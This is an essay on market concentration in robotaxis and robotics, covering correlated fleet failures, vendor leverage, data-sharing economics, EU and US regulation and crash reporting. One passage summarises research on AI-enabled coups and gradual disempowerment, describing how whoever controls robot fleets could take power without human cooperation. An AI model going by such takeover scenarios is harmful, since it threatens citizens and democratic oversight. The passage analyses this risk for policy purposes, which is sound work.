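Two fleets of 4,000 cars can have the same average number of stalls but very different risks. In one, each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling on any day, so a car stalls every two or three days. In the other, no car stalls for an average of 27 years, and then all 4,000 stall together. A city could easily cope with the first fleet, but it might be unable to get ambulances through traffic when the second fleet stalls.

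On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's staff helped its cars in California about 73 times an hour on average. If each of its roughly 1,200 cars in San Francisco asked for help once within the same ten minutes, requests would arrive at nearly 100 times that rate. Cars are likely to need more help in an emergency, but hiring enough staff to provide it would be very expensive, so the cars have to get better at handling emergencies on their own.

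Bad weather has also stopped whole services. Waymo suspended its San Antonio service in 2026 after floodwater swept one of its cars away, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. It also suspended service in Atlanta because of floods. Waymo had good reason to expect its other cars to make the same mistake, so suspending a whole service made more sense than taking every taxi driver in a city off the road after one drives into a flood.

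Software flaws can also affect many cars at once, as recent recalls show. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after at least 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles that month after one of its robotaxis wrongly predicted what another car would do. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they had been driving past stopped school buses. Cummings suggested that a faulty update might have caused the problem, and Waymo didn't directly address that.

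Attackers can exploit shared faults too. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several of Unitree's humanoid and four-legged robots that let someone nearby use Bluetooth to take control of them. They warned that one infected robot could infect others within range.

### One update can also repair every car

A shared fault is often easier to fix than thousands of separate ones, because a company can send one correction to all its cars. Waymo had already installed its fix for the gate collisions when it announced the May recall. Teaching every human driver in Texas to stop for school buses would take much longer.

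The correction has to work, though. Austin's school district reported more illegal passes of school buses after Waymo had installed a first fix. The machines also have to be able to receive the correction. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand because they wouldn't start. A robotaxi that stalls may also block a fire engine.

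Having several operators limits the damage on the worst day. Suppose each operator's software fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. A city with one operator loses its whole service one day in 100. A city with four equal operators loses a quarter of it on about four days in 100, but almost never loses all of it. The average loss is the same. What changes is the variance of the share of service lost, which equals

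p(1 − p) × HHI/10,000

where p is the chance that an operator fails on a given day. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) therefore also measures how unevenly failures are spread over time. By this measure, four equal operators have a quarter of a monopoly's variance.

The formula fails if the operators share a weakness. Four robotaxi brands that use the same driving software, chip or mobile network could all stop at once. So could different brands of factory robot that run Skild's policy. The risk of shared failures depends on the number of independently developed systems rather than the number of brands.

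### Depending on one operator

A company can also withdraw its machines deliberately, which gives it leverage over anyone who relies on them. In May 2016, Uber and Lyft left Austin after its voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Smaller apps soon replaced them because the drivers and their cars were still there. Uber and Lyft still returned a year later, when Texas overrode the rule. A robotaxi company would take its cars with it, so a city that relied on that company would find it harder to resist its demands.

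Factories face a similar problem when a supplier controls the software. Polish railway operators found that some trains made by Newag stopped working after independent workshops serviced them. In 2023, security researchers reported that the software contained code that disabled the trains in those workshops. Newag denied adding the code. A robot maker could keep customers just as effectively with software that stops a robot from starting after a rival's technician has opened it.

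The supplier can also charge more if switching is costly. A factory that would lose $10 million of output while it changed robots might pay an extra $2 million a year over a five-year contract to avoid switching. Within-user learning raises the cost of switching. A supplier can have this kind of power without a data lead over its rivals.

An army's dependence on one company can affect the outcome of an attack. In September 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to make its Starlink satellite internet available near Crimea so that unmanned boats could attack the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk refused. A company's owner made a decision that governments normally make. An army could face the same problem with its weapons if it bought robots whose maker controlled their updates.

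### Robots and political power

Some researchers worry about a much larger version of this problem. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse orders, as some did during the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991, and officials and workers can strike. If machines could do these jobs, a small group that controlled the machines would need the cooperation of far fewer people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes. If machines supplied most of both, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens, even without a coup.

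On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, Musk said he wouldn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had strong influence over it. He was arguing for a larger share of Tesla's votes, so that shareholders couldn't easily remove him. They approved his pay package the next month, and one of its targets is a million robotaxis in operation, according to Kothari. The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* applies to anyone who controls enough robots, including Musk, while he assumes that the danger lies in the wrong person gaining control.

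Today's robots are far from capable of this. They need people to charge them, repair them and rescue them when they get stuck, and those people could refuse. A few thousand taxis can block a city's streets, but that isn't enough to govern the city. The worry is about a future in which robots can replace most soldiers, police officers and technicians, including the people who maintain the robots.

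Competition between robot makers would help only partly. A government that bought from five companies would depend less on any one of them, but it could still command all the robots, so splitting up a dominant company wouldn't restore soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

### Supervising a few large firms

The opposing view is that a few large, well-known companies are easier to supervise than many small ones. The time needed to demonstrate safety supports this view. If 50 operators each had 80 cars, together they would drive as far as one fleet of 4,000. But if each used different software, a regulator couldn't simply combine their records, and each would need 57 years without a death to pass the test that the single fleet could pass in 14 months. A regulator can also order one large company to correct thousands of cars at once.

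However, a company with a large fleet won't necessarily publish its data. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company published enough mileage, and Waymo did so voluntarily. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports crashes, but they can't tell which company crashes more often.

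A regulator also loses a useful comparison if only one company is left. When two companies drive the same streets, a much higher crash rate for one suggests that it could do better. The regulator can compare a monopolist's cars only with human drivers, and the monopolist could beat that standard for years without improving.

Supervision also works only if regulators can stop a company from operating. California could suspend Cruise's driverless permit in 2023 because San Francisco barely depended on its cars. If most human taxi drivers had left the business, officials would find it much harder to suspend the city's only robotaxi operator, even after a worse crash.

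## Rules on data access, market power and safety

A city could more easily suspend a dangerous robotaxi operator if other companies could carry its passengers. If those companies mainly lack data, governments could help them by changing who controls fleet recordings. The company that runs the fleet usually controls them now.

### Who should own the data

Any number of firms can use the same data at once. A forklift can work in only one warehouse at a time, but every developer of self-driving cars could train on the same recording of a skid. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, build a model on this fact, using Tesla, Uber and Waymo as their first example. Each firm's output is

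Y = D^η × L

where L is labor, D is the data the firm can use and η measures how much data matters. Every sale produces more data. Their main example sets η at 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4%.

In the model, sharing data reduces customers' privacy. If every firm had all of their data, the loss would be as bad for them as a 10% cut in their consumption. A firm that sells its data also makes it easier for a newcomer to displace it. The table shows how the results change depending on who owns the data.

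| Who controls the data | Share of data that other firms use | Chance per year that a firm is displaced | Welfare compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who maximizes welfare | 56% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Customers | 49% | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| Firms, with data sales banned | 0% | 0% | 39.6% |

Firms that own the data hoard most of it because they fear losing their position to newcomers, and as a result this rarely happens. Customers who own the data don't have that fear, so they sell it to many firms and withhold only what they want to keep private.

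The welfare figures are much too large to apply to robots or cars. The example implies an economy of about 100,000 firms, so a ban on data sales leaves each firm with a tiny fraction of the total data. With 100,000 times as much data, a firm would roughly double its output, but four equal robotaxi companies that pooled their data would each increase their output by only about 9%.

Even 9% may be too high, because Jones and Tonetti assume that every firm's data is equally useful to all the others. Tesla's recordings contain no lidar signals, and recordings from a two-fingered gripper are of limited help to a robot with a five-fingered hand. If a rival's data were a quarter as useful as a firm's own, the gain from pooling would fall to about 3%. But the formula leaves out the jump in value when a car no longer needs a human in it, and a company just short of that point could gain far more than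 9%.

The case for customer ownership also depends on customers being unable to promise their data to a single firm, but real customers can. A robot maker could offer a warehouse a discount for exclusive rights to its recordings, and the data would be hoarded again. A ban on such contracts might therefore matter as much as ownership itself. Customer ownership also does not protect bystanders, since a car owner would be selling video of other people.

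### How expected sharing can hurt customers

Governments could instead order the leader to give its data to followers. Hagiu and Wright add such an order to their model of two competing firms. The firms have the same learning curve, the leader has already learned everything it can, and in each period there is some chance that the order takes effect. Once it does, the follower competes more strongly and customers get a better deal. Before then, however, a follower that expects free data has less reason to sell at a loss to collect its own, which lets the leader charge more.

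Suppose the data is worth $10 a ride, a firm learns all of it from one period of sales, and a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. The table compares no order with an order certain to take effect after one period. It shows the present value of a regular customer's gain relative to riding at cost in the leader's car as it was before any learning.

| How much better the follower's car is, apart from data | Customer's gain without an order | Customer's gain with an order |
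|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50.00 | $90.50 |
| $0.95 | $95.00 | $90.95 |
| $5.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| $10.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

When the follower's car is only $0.50 better, the order helps a lot because the leader would otherwise win every period and keep half of the value of its data. When the car is $5 better, the follower would win immediately without the order by offering a discount. With an order coming, the follower lets the leader win the first period, and customers pay more until the data arrives. When the car is $10 better, the follower wins immediately with or without the order.

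The order hurts customers in this example if the follower's advantage is between about $0.91 and $10. They lose at most about $9 and can gain as much as $90. Hagiu and Wright also find that the order never lowers total welfare, which includes the firms' profits.

The order may work less well in practice than in this model, where the leader has finished learning and so can't be discouraged from collecting data. Most robot makers have barely started learning, and they might spend less on sensors, labeling and unusual deployments if they expected to hand over their recordings. Prüfer and Schottmüller are more favorable to sharing, because in their model it can stop the market from tipping to one firm.

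### What the EU Data Act allows

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers some of the control that Jones and Tonetti recommend. Anyone who owns or rents a connected product can get free access to the data it produces and have the maker send that data to another company. The maker needs a contract with the customer to use non-personal data itself, and business customers can ask for compensation if they give up their right to share the data.

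However, the company that receives the data may not use it to develop a competing product. A warehouse could send its robot's recordings of slipping boxes to a repair firm, but not to a rival robot maker that wanted to train on them. A company that breaks this rule may have to erase the data and stop selling any products it made with the data. The ban is meant to protect makers' incentive to invest, but it also prevents the data sales that would do most to reduce a maker's data lead.

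A software supplier might get around the ban because the act allows recipients to develop new services for a product. A company such as Skild could argue that a replacement policy for the same robot is a service, not a competing robot. It is also unclear whether a warehouse that changes suppliers could use the old robot's recordings to train the new one on the warehouse's layout. If so, the act would weaken the hold over customers that a supplier gains from within-user learning.

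The act does even less for robotaxis. A company like Waymo runs its own cars, so its passengers probably don't count as users with a right to the data. The act also bars "gatekeepers", very large platform companies designated by the European Commission, from receiving data this way. Alphabet and Amazon are gatekeepers, which probably excludes their subsidiaries Waymo and Zoox, but Tesla isn't one.

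Changes under negotiation would make it easier for makers to refuse data requests. Makers can now refuse on trade-secret grounds only in exceptional circumstances and if they show that serious economic damage is highly likely. The Commission's proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws did not change the substance of this rule, but some governments wanted to relax it, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). A later compromise text dropped the words "exceptional circumstances" and replaced "highly likely" with "likely", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The compromise text would also let makers refuse if trade secrets were at high risk of reaching companies in countries with weaker protection.

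The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Parliament should settle its own in February, and the two will then negotiate, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The states' position would also let companies train AI on personal data when they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object. Together, these changes would favor companies that already have large collections of recordings, because they could train on more of the data and refuse more requests to share it. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) warned in April that the reform risked "concentrating control in data-holding companies". Parliament's committees have drafted a somewhat different version that adds oversight provisions to the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

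### Orders to share search data

Web search provides the best precedent for forcing a leader to share data with direct competitors. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to start giving other search engines anonymized data on rankings, queries, clicks and views in January 2027. The order applies Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). AI chatbots that search the web can also qualify for the data, according to *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026).

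The details of a data-sharing order may matter more than the principle of sharing. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, and that Google failed to have most of the unique queries removed. In its experiment, the small search engine Cliqz fell behind Google mainly on rare queries, which suggests why Google fought to remove them. An order covering driving data could fail if the leader handed over data from millions of ordinary miles but withheld rare events such as skids and near misses.

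Google's Kent Walker objected that the order would expose people's private searches to unfamiliar companies and put trade secrets at risk, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android to* (2026). Google has an interest in making this objection, but the privacy problem is real and would be worse for video, because removing every face, house number and license plate from a drive through a city is much harder than removing a name from a search query.

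In September 2025, an American judge, Amit Mehta, also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how users interact with results, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026. The order came almost five years after the government filed the case in October 2020. By comparison, Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Texas went from last to first in under six months.

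Neither precedent applies directly to robots or cars. The Digital Markets Act covers only listed services, such as search engines and app stores, and driving isn't one of them. The American order followed a finding that Google had illegally protected a monopoly, and a company doesn't break that law just by having more data than its rivals. The benefit of sharing data is also uncertain, since Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's click data would hardly change the two search engines' market shares.

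A court or regulator could instead make the leader license its trained software. A rival would then get the leader's driving skill without access to its video or a huge computing budget. But the competing brands would share the same faults, and the licensee might never learn to develop its own system.

### Mergers and hired teams

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms would like to merge into one giant company, because they could then use all the data without selling it to a rival. American law already bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the 2023 merger guidelines presume harm if a merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800.

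A merger between firms with market shares of a and b percent raises the index by 2ab. Waymo accounts for 87.5% of the driverless miles that it and Tesla drive. If it bought a company with a 1% share, the index would rise by 175 points, enough to trigger the presumption. But buying a start-up with no sales adds nothing to the index, however good the start-up's recordings and engineers are. Authorities can still challenge such a deal, but they have to show that the start-up would have become a serious competitor, which is much harder.

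Companies can also get most of what they want from a start-up without buying it. In August 2024, Amazon hired the three founders of the robot-software company Covariant and about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive license to its models. Covariant had trained those models on data from robots in its customers' warehouses. The company kept its name and could still license its technology to others, but it had lost the people best able to improve that technology.

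In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff, together with a license, counted as a merger, and then approved it. Other authorities could treat similar deals in robotics as mergers and require that the start-up's model stay available to competitors. The European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit in 2020 on the condition that Google keep Fitbit's health data out of its advertising business for ten years.

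Blocking a deal has risks too. Regulators' objections ended Amazon's planned purchase of iRobot, which then went bankrupt instead of becoming a strong independent competitor. Merger control is most useful while a start-up has other ways to raise money.

### Data that governments pay for

Public datasets avoid most of the legal problems of forced sharing. A government or research agency pays for recordings and publishes them, so no firm has to give up data it collected at its own expense. China's shared collection centers partly work this way, although they make most of their recordings for clients.

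A public dataset can help a newcomer build a first working product, but it is unlikely to contain many of the failures of a robot that is already 99.9% reliable. Governments could get more for their money by funding data that companies tend not to collect. For example, few of the recordings in RoboMIND 2.0 include touch data. A public set of difficult tests would also help customers compare robots, regardless of the data used to train them.

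Companies sometimes publish data voluntarily. Waymo has released driving data for research since 2019, and in 2025 it added 4,021 clips of rare situations, about 12 hours of driving. The license forbids commercial use. The data helps universities, but it gives competitors little of what Waymo has learned from hundreds of millions of miles.

### Crash reports and permits

Safety rules can require companies to disclose data without requiring them to help their competitors. The main rules for self-driving cars differ in what they require.

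| Place | Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NHTSA's Standing General Order | Companies report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance | In force since 2021, relaxed in 2025 |
| California | State testing and passenger-service permits | Companies need permission for each stage and report on their operations | In force |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Cars must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | Passed, with the full system planned for late 2027 |
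| United Nations | Draft regulation on automated driving systems | Makers need a safety case, an audited safety process and monitoring on the road | A working group approved the draft in January 2026 |
| China | National standard GB 44497-2024 | Automated cars carry a recorder of how the system behaved | Mandatory for new models since January 2026 |

The American order has made much of the independent research on robotaxi crashes possible, but it doesn't require companies to report the mileage that researchers need to compare crash rates. Adding each company's monthly driverless miles by city would fix this at almost no cost. Waymo already reports its mileage in California, so companies can provide such figures. They may object that mileage reveals their business plans, but publishing the figures a few months late would remove most of that problem.

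Congress has considered replacing some of the current rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in February 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also let each maker sell up to 90,000 cars a year under an exemption from federal safety standards, up from 2,500. Requiring a safety case would be fairer to newcomers than requiring a long mileage record, but the higher limit would mainly help companies that can build tens of thousands of cars without steering wheels.

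A permit can be easy or almost impossible for a small company to get, depending on how much testing it requires. California's motor-vehicle department proposed in 2025 that developers complete at least 50,000 test miles at each stage. A hundred cars that each drive 200 miles a day could do that in two and a half days, but they would need decades to establish their death rate. Meeting the minimum therefore can't show that a car is safe, so the department has to rely on the rest of the application and on its power to suspend the permit later.

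The British act deals most directly with companies hiding crashes. It makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if this leads to a death or serious injury, and senior managers can be liable too. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. If the act had applied to Cruise, its executives would have had a stronger personal reason to correct the report that didn't mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

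China has gone further in restricting how companies collect data. After a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car in March 2025, the industry ministry told carmakers not to test unfinished driver-assistance software on their customers. Tesla collected much of its supervised mileage in the United States from customers using software it called a beta. A similar American rule would have slowed the growth of Tesla's fleet, but also reduced the incentive to put immature software on public roads.

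There is no equivalent of the crash-reporting order for robots other than cars. American employers must report workplace deaths and serious injuries, and makers of consumer products must report dangerous defects. But if a home robot dropped a pan of hot oil near a child, nobody would have to report it as long as nobody was hurt and the maker found no defect.

### Sharing an incident or sharing the recordings

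A company can tell others about a danger without sharing its training data. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the lesson for other developers was that, after a collision, a car must check for a person underneath before it moves. They could test their own cars for that fault without seeing Cruise's video.

Test scenarios add more detail. A scenario file for the skid that Elluswamy described would list the road's shape and each car's position and speed from moment to moment. Another company could run the file in its own simulator with thousands of variations, whatever sensors its cars used. The file would be far smaller than a video and would contain no faces. The University of Warwick helps run Safety Pool, a library where developers and regulators can exchange such scenarios.

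| What a company shares | Help to rivals' safety | Help to rivals' training | Privacy risk | Effect on the incentive to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report | Moderate | Very small | Low | Very small |
| Test scenario | Large for dangers involving movement | Small to moderate | Low | Small |
| Full recordings | Large | Potentially large | High | Potentially large |

Scenarios can't completely replace recordings. If a car failed because low sun hid a cyclist from its camera, a list of positions would leave out the cause. A company choosing which incidents to share will also be tempted to leave out the embarrassing ones. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who come forward. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

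Companies should get less protection than pilots, because they can gain so much from hiding a fault. A reasonable compromise would be to keep voluntary reports of near misses out of lawsuits while making crash reports compulsory and public. If a security flaw lets an attacker take over a robot, the robot's maker should first tell other companies that use the same component, and tell the public only after they have had time to fix it.

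Sharing incident data would slightly reduce the value of a company's data lead, and so weaken the incentive to deploy too early. It would do little to help a company that is far behind catch up, because most of what companies learn from their fleets comes from failures that never become incidents.

### Which rules suit which cause of concentration

If fleet data does leave one or two winners, a government that wants competition must order the leader to share recordings of rare failures or license its software. It would have to act while rivals still have customers and engineers, because a company that has closed can't use the data. Authorities should also stop the leader from buying other fleets. The Data Act would help little in its present form, because it bans the kind of training that rivals would need to do.

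If data leads are small or short-lived, an order to share data would mostly add costs and could make companies that are behind compete less hard. It would be better to protect the ways they catch up by preventing exclusive contracts for customers' data, reviewing deals that hire away a start-up's team, and letting customers take their own recordings to a new supplier. Public datasets would help these companies catch up faster but wouldn't be essential.

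If capital, factories and operations decide the market, the rules on data would have little effect. A newcomer would need permits that a small fleet can earn, places to charge its cars and a way to reach passengers. Regulators might pay more attention to who controls depots and booking apps than to who has the most video. A city could help newcomers by refusing to give one operator exclusive access to its airport or station.

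Mileage reports, penalties for hiding crashes and shared test scenarios would improve safety in all three cases, so governments can introduce them without knowing which view is right. A data-sharing order is harder to time. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, waiting can let the market tip permanently, but in Hagiu and Wright's, an order can hurt customers if the follower already has a strong product. Crash rates by company and city would help a regulator judge how far behind the followers are, which is another reason to start collecting mileage now.
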